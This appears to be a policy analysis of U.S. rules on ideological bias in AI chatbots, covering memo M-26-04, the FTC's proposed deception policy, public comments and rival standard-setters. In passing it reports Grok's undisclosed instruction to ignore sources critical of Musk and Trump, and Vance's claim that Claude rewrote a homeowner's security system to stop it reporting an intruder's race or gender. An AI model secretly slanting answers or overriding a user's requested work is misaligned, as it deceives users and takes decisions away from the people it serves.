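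On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. That December, the White House budget director issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to tell agencies how to apply them.

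The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

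The memo turns these principles into contract terms. Every new contract for a language model must include them, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt, although the budget office encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
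- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to tell the vendor about answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, any training done abroad, and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. It should avoid demanding the most sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

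Agencies also had until March 11, 2026, to give their staff a way to report violations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. That is a much heavier penalty than any in the fact-checkers' code, but the complaints procedure has a familiar gap, since it serves federal employees who use the model and not people whose claims the model has judged.

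The Department of Energy acted on the memo in May, when its *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) made the policy mandatory across the department, with internal controls, documentation standards and contractual safeguards. The letter covers how the department develops, uses and buys AI systems. Only the contracting officers of the department and its nuclear security agency can definitively interpret how such letters affect a contract, so a dispute over whether a model is neutral could go to someone whose expertise is procurement.

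The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it, whereas the department's letter stays in force until someone rescinds it.

### What the rules leave undefined

The memo does not define ideological dogma, give an example of an answer that would violate the principles, or set a required test or pass mark. The choice of test could decide who gets a contract. In November 2025, a pass mark of 90% on Anthropic's even-handedness test would have excluded GPT-5 and Llama 4. In The Washington Post's 2026 test, a 10% limit on purely left-leaning answers would have excluded every chatbot except Gemini. Grok and the chatbot from right-wing Gab would both have failed.

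The order gives some clues about what its drafters intended. It lists "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" as objectionable ideas, according to a joint comment by the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026). Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, described the order as aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion. It adds that the memo itself is much drier and reads more like the government's rules for high-risk contracts.

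That list can bring the two principles into conflict. Whether employers discriminate unintentionally is partly an empirical question. A model that accurately reports the research on it meets the truth-seeking principle, but it may look ideological to an official who has read the order.

Another difficulty is that the neutrality principle forbids developers to encode partisan judgments *intentionally*, but the tests described in the previous section measure only a model's answers. A model could lean left because of its training text, without anyone having planned it. A bad score would therefore be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the developer broke the rule.

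The list of possible disclosures also omits changes a vendor made to please the federal government. An agency can ask about changes made to comply with the regulations of any other government, which would include Colorado's and China's.

This applies only to what the government buys for itself. It could still affect the chatbots the public uses, because a company may find it easier to train one model for everyone. But the memo lets vendors offer agencies customisable instructions on top of a base model, so a company could probably comply without changing what other customers see.

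### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that would reach those other customers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In its announcement of July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, sets out the theory, which runs roughly as follows:

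1. AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to be accurate, objective and useful.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect this.
3. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal defeats that expectation.
4. This may be deception, even if the company did it to obey a state law.
5. The company can protect itself by telling users what it is doing, but prominently, not in the fine print.

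The policy generally doesn't count honest mistakes as violations. A chatbot that gets a third of its verdicts wrong because the technology is poor would be in much less trouble than one designed to get a few wrong. This makes sense as a rule against deception, but it would do little to make AI arbiters more accurate.

The proposal also challenges state laws. A second executive order, from December 2025, had told the commission to explain how Section 5 applies when states require companies to alter "truthful outputs". The commission argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Its main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, Reuters, 2026) reports that, under the commission's view, training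 a chatbot not to discriminate against particular groups could itself break federal law.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects as false the assumption behind that example, that addressing discrimination in an AI system creates ideological bias and makes the system less accurate. The center has a point, since correcting a system that underrates qualified applicants from one group makes it more accurate. But some corrections could make a system less accurate, and the only way to tell which kind a particular change is would be to examine that system.

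Little case law supports the theory. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one concerned ordinary misleading claims about what an AI product could do. In a March letter, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) had already warned that none of the commission's AI consumer protection cases seemed to have produced a decision on the merits. Unlike earlier policy statements, this one had no settled law to summarise.

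The commission could have used a real example, Grok's undisclosed instruction to ignore certain sources critical of Musk and Trump. If a company advertises a chatbot as truth-seeking and secretly gives it such an instruction, the theory of deception looks fairly strong.

By early December 2026, the commission had announced no final version. The comment period closed on July 31, and PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the agency had not said whether or when it would adopt the statement. Even a final statement would only tell companies how the commission interprets existing law, and the commission would still have to bring and win a case to punish anyone.

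### The comments for and against

Some commenters supported the proposal at least in part. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank focused on national security, called it an important step in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), but thought it missed foreign propaganda. The foundation's own research found that American models cite state-aligned media disproportionately when people ask about international conflicts. These outlets publish a lot for free, while many independent newspapers are behind paywalls. The foundation wants chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on an adversary's state media. This would help users of an AI arbiter without anyone having to rule on whether the answer was true.

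Sayyed (2026) agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and that the commission can act against express claims that are demonstrably false. Many opponents would probably accept both points, but they disagree with the commission about *implied* promises. The draft, as TechFreedom (2026) quotes it, refers to "explicit and implicit claims of accuracy and neutrality". If every chatbot implicitly promises neutrality just by answering questions, the commission must define neutrality before it can determine who broke the promise.

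The joint comment from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF makes the fullest case that this would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It explains that a newly trained model only continues text and is not much use until developers train it further, partly on people's judgments about which answers are better. Every usable chatbot is the product of such choices, so there is no unaltered version for the commission to compare it with. An individual statement can be accurate or inaccurate, but the three groups think it makes no more sense to call a whole chatbot accurate than a whole search engine.

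In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to display as protected expression and said that government has no business deciding "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The three groups ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. Few people would regard it as consumer protection if an agency declared that papers implicitly promise the truth and required any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

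The newspaper comparison is persuasive for AI arbiters, because a verdict on a disputed political claim is much like an editorial judgment. It is weaker for AI in general. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation that also raised First Amendment concerns, points out that people use models in many ways, only some of which count as protected speech. *Moody* was about social media feeds, so a court would have to extend it to chatbots.

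The argument that no neutral baseline exists proves less than the three groups suggest. Every model reflects its developers' choices, but a company can still lie about which choices it made. The secret instruction in Grok would have been misleading whether or not a perfectly neutral Grok was possible.

The groups' stronger argument is that a later commission could use the same power to decide that a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety suppress accuracy, and demand changes or disclaimers. They say they would object just as much to that. They also accept that the order on government purchases may well be lawful, since a government can generally choose what it buys.

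The dispute cut across left and right. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise and limited government, also objected on First Amendment grounds. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, agreed that state laws raise free-speech problems but did not think "trading many regulators for one" would solve them. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* argues that enforcement would require officials to compare each model's stated ideology with its code and answers, which amounts to the government judging ideology.

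Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) mentions a former FTC lawyer who sarcastically asked the agency for a quarterly "schedule of values" so that companies would know which ideologies to support. The joke is about vagueness, which can be useful to a regulator because a company that doesn't know what is allowed may change its model after a phone call, long before any court considers the matter. The joint comment argues that the proposal invites this kind of informal pressure, which lawyers call jawboning.

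The commission's theory could also be used against the administration. According to Inside Privacy, the commission's own examples of possible deception include changing answers in response to political pressure. A company that quietly adjusted its chatbot to please federal officials could therefore be deceiving its other users.

### What officials and companies say

Vice President JD Vance made the conservative case in a speech at Samford University on December 1, 2026. He said that the creators of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were extremely secular and extremely progressive, and that without accountability they would embed their worldview in every answer. As an example, he said that Anthropic's Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers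 of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). Even if his account is accurate, one incident with a security system is weak evidence about how models judge political claims.

Vance is right that most chatbots lean left on policy, as several kinds of test have found. He attributes this to their makers' politics, but similar training on similar text seems a more likely cause. If the makers' politics were the cause, Musk's Grok and Gab's Arya shouldn't lean left, yet both often gave only left-leaning arguments in The Washington Post's test.

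*The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026) responds to the exception for Musk by describing him as the one developer "who's been caught doing it". Musk had publicly promised to change Grok after disliking an answer, and the studies of chatbots on X describe no comparable episode involving another American company. Many of Vance's listeners may not mind, because people rarely object to bias in their favor.

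Vance also asked of these machines, "who do they answer to?" Better accuracy scores would not answer that question, because it is about legitimacy. His critics ask the same question about the government. EFF accuses the administration of trying to "strong-arm" companies into changing their models to suit its agenda. Both sides now say they are defending free speech, Vance from the models and EFF from the officials who want to change them.

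The companies mostly answer by publishing their own rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. Political neutrality isn't one of the five values, though honesty and human agency partly overlap with it.

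Published rules are better than secret ones because outsiders can compare a chatbot's answers with them. But faithfulness to human intent is an awkward basis for an arbiter, because when two people in an argument consult the same chatbot, each wants to win, and it can't satisfy both. OpenAI can also change its rules whenever it chooses, without its critics' agreement.

When Reuters asked about the FTC's proposal in July, Google declined to comment, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond, according to PYMNTS. Their silence is understandable because they sell to the government, but it leaves unclear whether they would resist official pressure.

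### Governments with referees of their own

*Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes how authoritarian states have taken over the language of fact-checking. Russia sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network. It also sponsors War on Fakes, a project that endorses claims fitting the official line and dismisses others as manipulation. Fact-checkers linked to the Iranian regime pointed to AI-altered photographs of protests and argued that the protests themselves were staged, a conclusion that could be false even if they were right about the photographs.

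AI gives these governments a more powerful tool because they can influence both the training data and the finished model. The Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censor questions about the war in Ukraine and Chinese domestic politics. Chinese models also restrict discussion of Russian politics, and China's DeepSeek often replies that a sensitive subject is beyond its scope. Russia has begun drafting a law to ban ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the BRICS group of emerging economies has called for national models to counter Western dominance.

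Asmolov says epistemic sovereignty is at stake, meaning the authority to decide what counts as knowledge within a political community. If each country has its own model and fact-checkers, their verdicts may contradict each other, leaving citizens with no shared facts to argue from. He thinks democracies could contribute to this too by building national models.

Asmolov cites a claim by the head of the Russian news agency TASS that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information, but he treats it as a statement of intent, not proof of a working system. The American measures are not equivalent to Russia's, because M-26-04 governs purchases, the FTC's proposal has not been adopted, and the proposal's opponents criticized it publicly without putting themselves in danger.

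Asmolov proposes that AI stop arbitrating. A chatbot would instead describe how different groups see an event, what each assumes, and what they have in common. He thinks a government would find this harder to exploit than a simple verdict of true or false. The approach may suit a long conflict in which both sides have real grievances, but it suits a disputed vote count badly, because the votes were either counted or not. A government could also control which perspectives its chatbot presents, so the proposal depends on the independence that authoritarian systems lack.

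### Six candidates for setting the standard

None of the experiments described so far compared all the possible standard-setters, so ranking them takes some judgment.

| Who sets the standard | Independence | Expertise | Accountability | Acceptance by the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Low, because officials belong to a party | Strong on advertising law, weaker on disputed facts | Elections and courts | Low while opponents hold office |
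| Developer | Low, with profits and contracts at stake | Best knowledge of the model | Customers can leave | Falls once people link the maker to the other side |
| Platform owner | Low, since it profits from the posts | Knows what is spreading | Users and advertisers can leave | Depends heavily on the owner |
| Independent auditor | Fair, depending on who pays | Strong on measurement | Weak unless it publishes its methods | Uncertain |
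| Cross-party panel | Fairly high as a group | Weak on specialised claims | Weak unless its votes are public | Probably the best, at the price of deadlock |
| User choice | High | Often low | Users live with their own choice | High for the user, none for the opponent |

Government is the most formally accountable candidate, but probably the least likely to be accepted. The FTC's chairman said in the announcement that public comments would help produce a policy that advances President Trump's goals for American AI. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Letter to FTC Regarding Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) argued that aligning the agency with a political agenda undermines its credibility as an independent body. Democrats would have little reason to trust this commission if it found a chatbot neutral, and Republicans would feel the same about a commission under a Democratic president.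 The fact-checkers' code bars outlets under the editorial control of a state or a party for much the same reason.

Auditors can measure bias without owning the model, and they can catch a company that breaks its own rules. But an audit probably reassures mainly people who already respect auditors. Fact-checkers had auditors too, and most Republicans still thought the fact-checkers favoured one side.

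The cross-party panel is the only candidate that gives people on the losing side a share in the decision. A sceptical Republican has more reason to accept Republican panels' ratings of news sites than any expert's report. But the notes on Spencer Pratt's votes show how easily such a system gets stuck. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, people also rated a panel of experts well above a jury of users. The researchers Rozado and Tetlock, whom the joint comment quotes, point out that even a perfectly representative panel has the prejudices of its time. They were writing about the people who rate chatbots' answers.

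User choice avoids all these problems because it doesn't produce a common verdict. It works well for someone who wants help understanding the news, but badly for two people who want to settle an argument.

Defining neutrality and testing for it could be separate jobs. A cross-party panel could describe a fair answer, an auditor could test for it, and the developer could publish its instructions and the test results. The government would act only against companies that lied about their instructions or results, which is roughly the part of the FTC's theory that Sayyed supports. Nobody would then both write the rule and decide who had broken it. The weak point is how the panel is chosen, because whoever appoints its members inherits the suspicion that now falls on developers and regulators.

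### The old charges and their new targets

Critics made five main complaints about human fact-checkers. AI has changed the target of each one, and some have grown.

| Charge against fact-checkers | AI counterpart | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| They choose claims unfairly | A platform's AI chooses which posts to flag or write notes on | Almost disappears when users choose the claim; persists otherwise |
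| Their grading is subjective | Models interpret loose wording, and officials interpret "ideological" | Persists |
| Their staff and funders are partisan | Developers, owners and government customers have political interests | Grows |
| They limit how far posts spread | AI removes posts, or quietly slants private answers | Shrinks for public replies; grows for removals and private answers |
| They offer little chance to appeal | Users complain to the company or ask the chatbot again | Persists, and may grow |

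The charge about staff and funders has grown mainly because control of AI systems is concentrated. A single change to a popular chatbot's instructions can alter its answers for everyone overnight, whereas a biased editor at a fact-checking outlet could affect only that outlet's work. Fact-checkers depended on Meta's money, and a developer with large federal contracts similarly has a reason to care what officials think of its answers.

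Grok's public replies don't reduce a post's reach, so the complaint about lost reach mostly doesn't apply to them. But a slanted answer in a private chat may be harder to detect than a label on Facebook, since nobody else sees it. Vance's speech and the FTC's proposal both address this hidden influence, and the concern is reasonable whatever one thinks of the remedy.

Ways to appeal a judgment have improved least. Fact-checking outlets did have to publish a corrections policy. Under M-26-04, a federal employee can report a biased answer, and the vendor can lose a contract over it. But an ordinary person whom a chatbot wrongly contradicts in public can still appeal only to the company or to the chatbot itself.
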